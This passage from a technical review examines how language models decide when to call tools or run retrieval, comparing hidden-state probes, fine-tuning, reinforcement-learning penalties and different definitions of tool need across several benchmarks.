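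The average loss of 1.7 points includes a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B and a gain of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The larger model mostly ignored the suggestion. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced its calls only from 2,976 to 2,804, and its accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%. Its gain must therefore come mainly from starting the reply with such a sentence, whichever one the probe selected.

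The researchers also tried a stricter version, which the model cannot ignore because the reply already starts with the opening of a tool call or of a final answer. This gave them control over Llama-3.3-70B, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model made 1,830 calls and its accuracy fell to 56.0%.

On search questions, much of the saving from Probe and Prefill probably came from fewer repeated searches, not from spotting questions that needed none. On 250 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-4B normally made 802 searches, more than three per question, and got 26.0% right. With Probe and Prefill it made 404 searches and got 28.8% right. Telling the model instead that tool use was mandatory cut the total to 367 searches and left accuracy at 26.0%.

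The probe itself takes less than a millisecond, since the model has to process the prompt anyway. Preparing the probe takes more work, because the developer needs a model with open weights and a set of tasks with known answers, and has to run the model on those tasks without tools to get the labels. The labels depend on what the model can do, so the developer has to collect them again for each new model.

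### Probes on sparse features

A When2Tool probe gives a score but no reason for it. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tried to show the reason with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Researchers can label a feature, for example as "numerical data", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Tatsat and Shater trained probes on such features from GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B.

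The data were recorded multi-step tasks, and a step counted as needing a tool if the next recorded action was a tool call. The label is therefore the same for both models and does not show whether either would fail without the tool. The table gives the probes' results on held-out steps.

| Model | Needed, predicted | Needed, missed | Not needed, predicted | Not needed, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
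| GPT-OSS-20B | 760 | 267 | 741 | 225 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 691 | 236 | 610 | 284 |

The accuracy is (760 + 741) / 1,993, or 75.3%, for GPT-OSS-20B and (691 + 610) / 1,821, or 71.4%, for Gemma 3 27B. Always predicting a tool call would have scored about 51% on both. The MCC is 0.51 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.43 for Gemma 3 27B.

Probes on the original hidden states were more accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0%. Tatsat and Shater accept lower accuracy in exchange for features that an auditor can inspect. For GPT-OSS-20B, the five most predictive features had labels such as "mathematical expressions, numbers", "legal and formal language" and "coordinates, measurements". The strongest features for Gemma 3 27B included punctuation, quantities and years. These labels, which a language model helped to write, describe the text of the task, and none of the listed features concerns doubt or missing knowledge.

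The researchers also set the ten strongest GPT-OSS-20B features to zero, which reversed the probe's prediction on four of ten steps. This shows that the probe relies on those features, but Tatsat and Shater note that it does not show that the model uses them to decide whether to call a tool.

### Knowledge of limits or signs of difficulty

Sun and colleagues conclude that models "already know" when they need tools, but a probe may instead detect how difficult a task looks. A person can tell that 20 + 20 is easier than a product of two long numbers without knowing anything about the model that has to solve it. If the hidden state records the length of the numbers, a probe can learn that the model usually fails on long ones, but that information would come from the probe's training labels.

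The difficulty levels alone cannot explain the high AUROCs. Qwen3-14B solved 77.9% of the easy tasks, 58.1% of the medium tasks and 15.2% of the hard tasks without tools. At these rates, a classifier that used only the difficulty level would have an AUROC of about 0.78, well below the probe's 0.96.

Some of the difference could come from the probe recognising the type of task. If a model solves most easy sums but few easy puzzles about codes, ranking all the code puzzles higher will improve the AUROC even among easy tasks. The list of tools may also reveal the type of task, since each environment has its own list. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) shows that the hidden state at the last prompt token depends on this list. The researchers kept each request the same but removed the requested tool from the list, then tried to predict from the hidden state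 which tool the model would choose instead. In 21 cases, only one of the two last-layer states, before or after the removal, gave the right prediction, and in 18 of these it was the state after the removal.

Sun and colleagues checked whether the probe depends on particular environments by training it on three of the five single-step environments of each kind and testing it on all five. The balance between calls and accuracy hardly changed. But this is a weak test, because three of the five test environments were also in the training data.

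Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on difficulty alone, using easy tasks as examples of no need and hard tasks as examples of need. At a threshold of 0.7, this probe gave Qwen3-4B an accuracy of 82.2% with 0.469 calls per task. The probe trained on the model's actual failures gave 84.8% with 0.456 calls, an improvement of only 2.6 points. The comparison is uneven, because the difficulty probe had 600 training tasks instead of 900 and none of medium difficulty. They say that their results do not establish that the probe trained on failures is independent of surface difficulty.

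Factual questions are a harder test, because a question about an obscure date can look just like one about a famous date. The lower AUROCs on question-answering datasets fit the critics' account, and so do the results of Cheng and colleagues, who trained probes on each model's own failures. For most models, the probes had an MCC above 0.4 across many layers on arithmetic, but at far fewer positions on TruthfulQA. They suggest that the length and form of an arithmetic problem show how hard it is, while a factual question gives few such clues.

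Cheng and colleagues then used the probe to force or block each call. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. Never calling the calculator would have achieved most of that drop, bringing the rate to about 14%, because only about 14% of the problems needed it. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is stronger. It needed the calculator on 41% of the problems, and the probe reduced its wrong choices from 37.8% to 14.8%, a lower rate than always calling or never calling would have given. On TruthfulQA, the rate of wrong choices with the probe was 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

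Another way to test the objection is to compare the probe with classifiers that see only the text, as Choo and colleagues did for their three properties. Classifiers based on words, short phrases or sentence meaning got all three properties right for 83% to 86% of the queries, against at least 92.5% for the probes. They then wrote queries with misleading words. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists, although the query itself gives the number. On these queries, the text classifiers fell to between 36% and 39% and the probes to between 58% and 62%.

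Hidden states therefore contain more than these simple word patterns. The probes' advantage over text classifiers was smaller for the property closest to tool need, whether a query requires outside information. On the 77 misleading queries for that property, the Llama-3.1-8B probe was right on 56 and the best text classifier on 50.

Neither comparison shows that the extra information concerns the model's own limits. A more direct test would take questions that only one of two models can answer and check whether each model's probe predicts its own failures better than the other's. Kadavath and colleagues ran a test of this kind on P(IK) with two models and found only a small advantage.

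## Training the model to decide

Probes read the decision from the model's hidden states because its own words don't reliably show it. Some researchers instead train the model so that its next token is a trustworthy decision and the system needs no separate classifier.

Training on examples is well suited to producing calibrated probabilities, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the examples of some kind of query include a tool call, the model should learn to call the tool with probability 0.7. This holds only for queries like those in the training data. The probability will also reflect the definition of need used to label the examples, so the source of the labels matters a great deal.

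### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, let a model produce its own labels. They started with GPT-J, which has 6.7 billion parameters, and a large collection of web text:

1. The model sees a few examples of calls and inserts possible calls into the text.
2. The system runs these calls.
3. The system keeps a call only if the result helps the model predict the words that follow.
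4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the text with the remaining calls.

The third step compares losses on the words that follow a call. L⁺ is GPT-J's loss when it sees the call and its result, and L⁻ is the lower of its losses with no call and with a call but no result. The system keeps the call if L⁻ − L⁺ is at least a chosen threshold. For example, in the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test", a calculator's output makes "29%" easier to predict. A call can't reduce the loss much if GPT-J already predicts the words well, so the labels depend on what GPT-J knows.

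After training, the model chose sensibly when to call a tool, but it was too cautious. On T-REx, a test of completing factual statements, it called a tool for 40.3% of the examples under greedy decoding. It got 44.3% of the remaining examples right, compared with 34.9% of the whole test when tool calls were disabled. These figures imply that, on the examples where it called a tool, it would have got only about 21% right without one. With the tool, it got 53.0% right.

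Schick and colleagues therefore let the model start a call whenever the call marker was among its ten most likely tokens. This rule is very lenient, because the tenth most likely token can't have a probability above 0.1. The share of examples with a call rose to 98.1%, and accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.5%. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the share rose from 8.5% to 100% and accuracy from 19.3% to 26.3%. The model was hardly choosing when to make a call, but this did no harm because the tools usually helped and the tests did not penalize calls.

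### A special token for retrieval

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added new tokens to the vocabulary of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. One group of tokens indicates whether to retrieve text. Others indicate whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether it supports the answer, and how useful the answer is.

GPT-4 supplied the retrieval labels by judging whether web documents would help produce a better response. The researchers trained a smaller model, the critic, to imitate these judgments, and it matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval decisions. The critic then inserted the new tokens and retrieved passages into about 150,000 training examples, and the researchers trained the final model to predict both the text and the tokens.

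When it answers a query, the trained model decides before each sentence whether to retrieve. The system can follow the most likely token, or compute a yes-score from the "Yes" and "No" forms of the retrieval token and retrieve when the score exceeds a threshold δ. These tokens avoid some problems of the ordinary words "yes" and "no", since they have no lower-case variants and can't begin a phrase such as "No problem".

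Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage retrieval, so the system searched unless "No" was at least four times as likely as "Yes". For a task that required citations, they set δ to 0 so that the system always searched. Raising δ sharply reduced retrieval on both datasets they examined. Accuracy fell more on PopQA, where they used only questions about little-known subjects, than on PubHealth, a test of health claims.

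The 7-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG got 54.9% of the PopQA questions and 72.4% of the PubHealth claims right. A Llama 2 model of the same size, trained on the same examples without the new tokens or passages and given retrieved text at test time, scored 48.7% and 64.3%. But Self-RAG also learned to use retrieved passages and to choose between several candidate answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning when to retrieve. The retrieval labels also don't depend on what Llama 2 knows, because GPT-4 assigned them by judging whether a task called for outside facts.

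### Examples of calling and not calling

Fine-tuning can also use ordinary tool calls. For *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) built questions that each need both the model's own knowledge and a tool. For instance, to name the newest chip from the company that Tim Cook runs, a model can recall that the company is Apple but has to look up the chip. GPT-4o split each question into steps, marked which steps needed a tool, and wrote a reason for each choice. The researchers discarded questions in which every step or no step needed a tool, then fine-tuned five models on the rest.

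The table compares two of the models with their original versions, which had the same tools and could choose when to use them. MATH contains competition problems, and GSM8K contains school maths problems that were not in the training data. The last column is the share of all questions on which the model called a tool although it could answer without one.

| Model and test | Calls per question | Accuracy | Unneeded use |
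|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 1.93 → 0.88 | 51.0% → 54.8% | 35.6% → 35.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 2.53 → 0.76 | 83.2% → 83.4% | 66.2% → 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 3.90 → 0.60 | 13.3% → 22.8% | 12.5% → 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 3.56 → 0.45 | 55.3% → 59.0% | 30.3% → 15.8% |

After training, Llama-3.1-8B made less than half as many calls on MATH, but it still used a tool needlessly on almost as many questions. It had mostly learned to stop making repeated calls on the same question. The same is probably true of MINTQA, a set of questions about new and obscure facts that nearly all need a search. Its calls there fell from 4.03 to 1.06 per question, and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 29.9%. GSM8K gives better evidence that the model learned when to call, because its needless tool use fell by more than 28 points on unfamiliar problems.

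The training could also increase tool use. On vague requests, where the tool was a question to the user, Mistral-Nemo went from asking 1.80 questions per request to 3.34, and its final summaries covered 82% of the users' stated preferences instead of 59%. One model, Mistral-Small, became less accurate on the MATH benchmark, dropping from 76.0% to 69.8%.

Qian and colleagues also trained a version that begins each step with a special token for reasoning, searching or asking the user. In 50 sampled decisions, the model gave its chosen token a higher probability when the choice was right than when it was wrong. They attribute this difference to their training but did not report the same test on an untrained model.

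### Labels from the model's own failures

GPT-4o's labels were the same for all five models, whereas Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, made separate labels for each model. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the model was right without a tool. Questions on which its success rate fell below a chosen threshold became examples of calling a tool, and the rest became examples of answering directly.

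The right cut-off depends on the cost of a call. Xu and colleagues score a system by

utility = accuracy − α × share of queries with a call

where α is 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for a call to DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. If the tool is always right, a call earns 1 − α and a direct answer earns the model's chance p of being right, so a call is worthwhile when p < 1 − α. The model should therefore use the calculator when its chance of success is below 0.8, but call DeepSeek-R1 only when it is below 0.4.

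The researchers trained some models to decide directly whether to call, which requires a new model for each cost of a call. They trained others to give an answer with a confidence score. This lets a developer change the threshold later, but the model must answer before it can call. The table shows utility multiplied by 100. The third column gives the best result from measures such as token probabilities or agreement between answers, each with its best threshold.

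| Model and task | Model's own choice | Best untrained measure | Best trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 75.3 | 79.8 | 87.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 58.3 | 69.0 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 43.0 | 54.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 79.0 | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 54.6 | 67.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 62.4 | 74.6 | 77.4 |

Training beat the best untrained measure in every row, by 1.2 to 7.9 points. Before training, the models called tools about equally often on questions they usually got right and questions they usually got wrong. After training, they called tools steadily less often as their success rate rose.

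Correct answers were essential to the labels. The researchers also tried labelling questions by how well the model's sampled answers agreed with each other, which needs no answer key. Qwen2.5-7B, trained on these labels to make the decision directly, had utilities of 79.3, 61.0 and 64.0. Measuring agreement for each query gave 87.1, 67.0 and 74.6, but requires generating several answers every time.

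The tools in this study were unrealistically good. Sun and colleagues describe them as simply returning the correct answer, and Llama-3.1-8B got 95.8% of the TriviaQA questions right when it always searched. The same model scored 61.0% with constant retrieval in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. A model with tools that return the correct answer only has to learn when it would fail alone, but with a real search engine it would also have to learn when the search will help.

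### Rewards for answers and charges for calls

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. This requires no examples of the right decision. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, needless calls don't lower the reward. *LightSearcher* and *Spurious Tool Use* both give this as a reason why search models trained for accuracy search too often.

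The obvious remedy is to subtract a charge c for each call. Let A₁ be the chance of a right answer with one call and A₀ the chance without. A model that calls with probability p then has an expected reward of

p(A₁ − c) + (1 − p)A₀

This is a straight line in p, so its maximum is at p = 1 if A₁ − A₀ > c and at p = 0 if A₁ − A₀ < c. If A₁ is 0.8, A₀ is 0.6 and c is 0.1, the model does best by always calling, even though it would usually be right without the call. Fully successful training would therefore push the call-token probability to 0 or 1 on every kind of query. The probability would then lead to good decisions but be a poor estimate of need, because a benefit only slightly above c would push it towards 1 just as a large one would.

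The right penalty for tool calls is hard to set. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a heavy penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned what they are good for. Researchers have therefore tried to penalize only the calls that the model could do without.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a reward with a penalty for each unneeded call, weighted by 0.5. GPT-5 Nano judges each call from the question, the type of tool and the input. It counts a call as needed if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, so the penalty does not depend on what the model being trained can do.

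*LightSearcher* (2025) bases the penalty for tool calls on the model's own past performance. During training, the system records the fewest calls the model has made while answering each query correctly. The reward for efficient tool use shrinks exponentially as the number of calls rises above that minimum. If the model has ever answered a query correctly from memory, the minimum is zero, so any search on that query reduces the reward.

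Another option is to reward useful calls. For tasks with images, *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) sets a reward equal to accuracy with a tool minus accuracy without one, or zero if the difference is negative. If six of eight attempts succeed with the tool and two of eight without it, the reward is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. *ToolVision* (2026) makes a similar comparison before reinforcement learning begins and uses it to choose the questions on which successful tool use earns extra reward.

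A reward can also cover queries that need no tool. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), the model gets a reward of 1 on such a query if it makes no tool calls and 0 if it makes any. On other queries, it loses reward only for calls beyond a budget based on the number of calls in a reference solution.

Reinforcement learning can increase tool calls as well as reduce them. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), it raised the average from less than one call per attempt to about one, and accuracy also rose on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The method had little effect on problems that the model never solved in 16 attempts, because training had no rewarded attempts to reinforce. Likewise, a model that never searches for some kind of query will not learn that searching helps.

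### Yes-scores after fine-tuning

The tests above mostly measure tool calls. Li and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's replies changes the yes/no answer. The table gives accuracy on Metatool with the short prompt, which contains no reasons for using tools and no worked examples.

| Model | First token, before | First token, after | Tuned threshold, after | MeCo probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
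| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 80.8 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 81.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 86.5 |

Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the first token by 8.9 to 22.5 points. Choosing a threshold after that added nothing for Llama-3-8B and lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.0 points for the other two models. Llama-3-8B's yes-scores had moved towards 0 and 1, which helps explain this result. If 97% of scores lie below 0.02 or above 0.98, moving the threshold from 0.5 to any other value between those limits can change at most 3% of the decisions. The decisions based on the few scores in between are often wrong, but moving the threshold can only change some from no to yes or some from yes to no, not both.

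The probe still added 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the first token did not capture everything useful in the hidden states.

The models may have learned the benchmark's standards more than their own limits. GPT-4-turbo scored 61.3% with the same short prompt, well below all three models trained on its replies. A small model is unlikely to have become better than GPT-4-turbo at judging its own abilities. It more likely learned from the training examples which kinds of request count as needing a tool, information that is missing from the short prompt.

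### Losses on unfamiliar tasks

Fine-tuning can make a model less accurate when the question changes. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on tasks that name one or more tools and ask whether the model needs them. With the short prompt, fine-tuning lowered its first-token accuracy from 80.3% to 61.0% when a single request came with one tool, and from 78.7% to 68.7% when it came with a list. But when the request came at the end of a conversation, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 54.0% to 78.5% with one tool and from 53.5% to 83.0% with a list.

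Accuracy may have fallen because of the mix of queries in the tests. In both tasks where it fell, a third of the benchmark's queries need a tool but come with irrelevant ones, so the right answer is no. A model that had learned to say yes whenever a request needs outside help would get these queries wrong. The conversation tasks contain no such queries. The mix of queries can't fully explain the drop, because with the longer prompt the model improved from 54.3% to 59.0% on single requests with a list.

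Thresholds helped again on the unfamiliar tasks. A new threshold, fitted to requests with one tool, raised the tuned model's accuracy from 61.0% to 68.7%, recovering 7.7 of the 19.3 points that fine-tuning had lost. A developer who fine-tunes a model should therefore keep some labelled examples of each new kind of query to refit the threshold, even if the threshold made no difference on the original kind.

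The problem extends beyond yes/no answers. *MATCH* (2026) makes the same criticism of fine-tuning on recorded tool calls, which it says generalises poorly to tools the model has not seen. It presents reinforcement learning as the alternative, because the model then learns from the results of its own calls.

### Fine-tuning that did not reduce calls

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same 900 tasks used to train their probes. They trained each model on its direct answers to the tasks it had solved without tools, and on full records of tool calls, results and final answers for the tasks it had failed. The table compares the fine-tuned models' results on 2,250 test tasks with those of the original models and of the probe at a threshold of 0.5.

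| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2%, 2,709 calls | 91.0%, 2,211 calls | 88.3%, 2,128 calls |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2%, 2,118 calls | 91.3%, 2,140 calls | 88.5%, 1,309 calls |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5%, 3,708 calls | 81.7%, 3,777 calls | 69.7%, 2,381 calls |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points in every model but reduced calls only in the smallest. More data did not help. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B scored 90.0% and made 0.998 calls per task, up from 0.941 before training. LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, gave 89.6% accuracy and 0.937 calls per task.

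Sun and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not teach the models which tasks need a tool. The totals alone can't establish this, because a model that stopped calling tools on easy tasks and called them more on hard ones could make the same number of calls and get more answers right.

Xu and colleagues also used labels from the model's own failures, but their models made far fewer calls. They had 10,000 examples by default and tools that nearly always gave the right answer, while When2Tool mixes 15 kinds of task whose tools require correctly formatted inputs. The form of the examples may also matter. In a long record of calls and answers, the choice to call takes up only a few of the tokens the model learns to produce, so training mostly teaches it to write valid calls and good answers. In Li and colleagues' examples, the choice is the first word of a short reply.

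Sun and colleagues note that their results apply only to the training methods they tried, and that stronger objectives or other settings might do better. They did not test reinforcement learning with a penalty for each call, which would directly discourage unneeded calls. Fine-tuning took hours on several GPUs, while the probe trained in seconds on a CPU.

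## What counts as needing a tool

Researchers judge a yes-score, a probe or a fine-tuned model by comparing its decisions with labels, so the accuracy they report can depend heavily on how they assigned the labels. In a test by Wu and colleagues that forced GPT-OSS-120B to search, the model wrote 500 paragraphs, each scored by the share of its claims that were correct. Without search, 350 scored below about 0.9. Search raised the scores of about 305 paragraphs but moved only 154 to a higher band (below 0.1, 0.1 to 0.9, or above 0.9).

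The accuracy of a system that always searches depends on what counts as needing a search. It would be right on 70% of these queries if needing a search means that the model did badly alone, 61% if it means that search helped at all, and 31% if it means that search helped enough to change the band.

### One label for every model

All three of those labels come from running the model. Many researchers instead have people or a strong model decide which queries need a tool, and use the same labels for every model they test. The labels of Metatool, the benchmark on which Li and colleagues fitted their thresholds, are of this kind. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *MetaTool Benchmark for Large Language Models*, started from the descriptions of 390 ChatGPT plugins. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write requests that would call for each plugin, checked the requests by hand, and removed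 simple sums such as 7 × 9. To label queries for the yes/no test, they used these rules:

1. Some requests clearly need a tool, such as those for live information, and some clearly don't, such as a request for a joke. Two experts had to agree on the label.
2. For requests in between, such as long calculations or summaries of long texts, the researchers first tried GPT-4. If it could not or would not answer, they labelled the request as needing a tool.
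3. They gave the remaining requests to eight models. If two experts found every model's answer good, the label was "no tool needed".
4. They discarded requests that only some of the models could handle.

The test has 515 queries that need a tool and 515 that don't, a total of 1,030, although Li and colleagues give it as 1,040. Because of the fourth rule, a single label per query fits the models of 2023 fairly well. But the rule also removes the queries on which models differ, and a developer can't simply write down in advance when to call a tool for those.

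The half of the test's queries that need a tool are plugin requests, while the other half come from public collections of everyday instructions and common-sense questions. A classifier can therefore score well by learning what a plugin request looks like.

Huang and colleagues prompted the model to decide "based on your own capabilities" whether it needs external tools. But the labels don't depend on those capabilities, so a model that can solve a problem labeled as needing a tool is marked wrong for correctly saying it needs none. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 99% of problems such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13 without a calculator, while Llama-3.2-3B solved 17%, so no single label for such problems suits both models.

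Huang and colleagues expected some tools to become unnecessary as models improved, so they had two experts record why a model would need each tool. The experts chose from four reasons: live or outside data, special input or output formats, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and personalisation or interaction. Better training can remove the need for help with a hard task, but a model will still need a tool to get live data such as tomorrow's air quality forecast.

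Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, MeCa, to cover conversations and requests that come with named tools. They collected scenarios from the web, invented 500 APIs to suit them, and generated queries from random samples of these APIs. People then checked every query. MeCa has 7,000 queries in 14 groups of 500.

The meaning of the label changes within MeCa. MeCa labels a request that needs outside help "yes" if the prompt names no tools, but "no" if it names only irrelevant ones. When the prompt names tools, the label therefore depends on whether those tools would help.

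MeCa also has 300 queries about retrieval, and these are much more clear-cut than most questions people ask. For the 150 that need no retrieval, Li and colleagues took well-known facts, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun, and had GPT-4-turbo write questions that these facts answer. For the 150 that need it, they generated questions from news articles published in the previous few months. The set has no questions about obscure facts that are neither common knowledge nor news, such as the year a village choir was founded.

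Clear-cut cases can still expose a bad method, but they are less useful for comparing good models. Llama-3-8B's first token was right on only 63% of the retrieval queries, a poor result given that half of them concern facts like the Earth's orbit. GPT-4-turbo scored 84%, below GPT-3.5-turbo's 86%, which Li and colleagues attribute to GPT-4-turbo having more recent knowledge and so triggering retrieval less often. If so, GPT-4-turbo was marked wrong for not retrieving facts it already had. The gap is at most six queries, so it could also be chance.

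### Need as a model's own failures

Cheng and colleagues reject fixed labels and instead label each problem separately for each model. They count a model as needing the tool if it fails at least once in ten attempts without it, at a temperature of 0.7. By this standard, Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 578 of 4,000 arithmetic problems and Llama-3.2-3B for 2,085. The two models' labels must therefore differ on at least 1,507 problems, and on each of these a fixed label would be wrong for one of the models.

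The share of queries that need a tool also depends on the number of attempts. The table gives this share in per cent.

| Model | Arithmetic, 5 tries | 10 tries | 15 tries | TruthfulQA, 5 tries | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.9 | 20.9 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 31.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 32.6 |
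| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.7 | 52.1 | 53.9 | 20.0 | 27.2 | 33.3 |
| Average | 26.2 | 32.0 | 34.7 | 22.5 | 28.2 | 31.4 |

The shares rise because each extra attempt is another chance to fail. If a model answers a query correctly with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one failure in N attempts is

P(label is "needed") = 1 − pᴺ

For p = 0.95, the chance of at least one failure is 23% with 5 attempts, 40% with 10 and 54% with 15. With enough attempts, every query that the model can get wrong would count as needing a tool. At least one failure is more likely than not when p is below about 0.87 for 5 attempts, 0.93 for 10 and 0.95 for 15. The number of attempts, N, therefore sets how reliable a model must be to answer without a tool.

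Near these values, the label depends partly on chance. If two researchers each sampled ten attempts at a query with p = 0.95, they would assign different labels 48% of the time. Even a signal that measured p perfectly could predict the label of such a query only 60% of the time. Some of the errors that researchers attribute to a probe or a yes-score may come from noise in the labels.

Cheng and colleagues argue that their strict standard suits real use, where a model that is only sometimes right still benefits from help. A user normally asks once and can't tell a lucky answer from a reliable one. A developer can also apply the standard without choosing a tool. Cheng and colleagues report that changing the number of attempts or the temperature does not affect their main conclusions, including that models often call tools they don't need and skip ones they do need. When the temperature increased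 from 0.5 to 0.9, the average share of arithmetic problems that needed a tool rose only slightly, from 29.9% to 33.3%.

A tool won't always do better where a model fails, though. A model may not know what year a village choir was founded, but a search won't help if nobody has published it.

### Whether the call helps

Wu and colleagues separate the decision into three questions:

- **Need:** does the model fall short of an acceptable score without the tool?
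- **Utility:** how much does the score change when the model uses the tool?
- **Affordability:** is the gain worth the cost of the call?

They define utility as

Δ = s(with tool) − s(without tool)

where both scores lie between 0 and 1. Since no score can exceed 1, Δ can be at most 1 − s(without tool). A perfect answer has nothing to gain from a call, and a poor one has much to gain but may not gain it. Need depends only on the model and the query, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it. This makes utility harder to predict, and Wu and colleagues had less success in estimating it from hidden states.

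GPT-OSS-120B's paragraphs show how far need and utility can diverge. All 350 paragraphs that fell short without search counted as needing it, but search moved fewer than half of them to a higher band. Of the rest, 188 stayed in the same band and 8 dropped to a lower one. Search also made 32% of the 150 already good paragraphs worse.

One of these described "Sky Blue". Without search, the model wrote about the colour, and all its claims were correct. With search, it got pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and about a women's team in New Jersey. It wrote about the clubs instead, and only 58% of its claims were correct.

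The amount of harm also depends on what the researchers measure. When they had a language model rate the paragraphs on a five-point scale, search lowered 11.4% of the top ratings for completeness and 8.5% of those for relevance. The paragraph about the colour scored well on accuracy partly because it made safe claims, such as that people associate sky blue with calm.

#### GPT-5.5 and the hindsight optimum

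Wu and colleagues compare each model's choices with a hindsight optimum, which is calculated from each query's scores with and without the tool and uses the tool only where it raised the score. The table gives GPT-5.5's results and, in brackets, the share of queries on which it used the tool.

| Task | Never call | Always call | Own choice | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing people, places and things | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
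| Factual questions from real users | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 (32%) | 0.94 (40%) |
| Short factual questions | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.66 (49%) | 0.76 (11%) |
| Word problems with large numbers | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 (29%) | 0.76 (4%) |
| Chains of multiplications | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 (66%) | 1.00 (1%) |

The first three tasks use web search, and the last two use a calculator. The figures for a sixth task, squaring very large numbers, are inconsistent. They list GPT-5.5 as solving 81% without the calculator, but also list calling it every time as optimal.

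On the descriptions, GPT-5.5 searched nearly as often as the optimum but scored 0.09 lower, so it searched on the wrong queries. Always searching raised the average score there by only 0.01, because search added 0.09 by improving some paragraphs and subtracted 0.08 by worsening others.

Better decisions about when to search would probably gain less than the full gap of 0.09. GPT-5.5 ran at a temperature of 1, so two answers to the same prompt can differ by chance, and choosing the better one afterwards raises the average even if search does nothing. For example, if every answer had an equal chance of scoring 0.8 or 1.0, the average would be 0.9, but the better of two would average 0.95. Comparing the optimum with the better of two answers written without search would show how much of the gap is due to chance. Wu and colleagues describe the optimum as an upper bound that no real system could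 follow.

On the short factual questions, constant searching lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57. This may be partly because the answer key is out of date. It lists Warren Buffett as the chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, a post he left at the end of 2025, so an up-to-date search result could lead to a correct answer being marked wrong. The key can't fully explain the drop, because GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.76 with constant searching against the same key. Still, errors in the reference answers can distort a measure of utility.

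A tool that always computes correctly can still have negative utility. On the word problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.18 without the calculator and 0.02 when forced to use it, because it often failed to write a valid calculation or use the result. It needed help on 82% of the problems, but choosing in hindsight when to use the calculator would have raised its score only to 0.19. Labels based on need would therefore reward the model for calling the calculator on most problems, even though the calls would rarely help.

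The argument for labelling by utility is that developers add a tool to get better answers, and utility measures whether the answers improve. But each label applies only to one combination of model, tool and scoring method, and the developer must run every query both with and without the tool to get it. Changing the search engine may matter less than this suggests, since Wu and colleagues found consistent results on the descriptions with three other search services.

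#### Calls under a budget

If a system can make only K calls, it should use them on the K queries with the largest gains. Wu and colleagues tested whether models could manage a budget themselves. They told each model that it had $10,000 for 500 queries, what each call cost, and how many calls it had made.

When the prompt also stated how many calls remained, most models made fewer calls as the price per call rose, but they still overspent. When the models had to work out that number themselves, none kept its spending under control. Models were also poor at saving calls for the queries that would benefit most. A developer should therefore enforce the limit in software and use a separate score to rank the queries.

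### The cost rule

Without a fixed budget, the developer can compare the expected gain from each call with its cost. Let p be the chance that the model is right alone, q the chance that it is right with the tool, and c the cost of a call as a fraction of the value of a right answer. If a right answer is worth 20 cents and a call costs 1 cent, c is 0.05. Answering alone is worth p on average, and calling the tool is worth q − c. The system should therefore call the tool when

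q − p > c, or equivalently p < q − c

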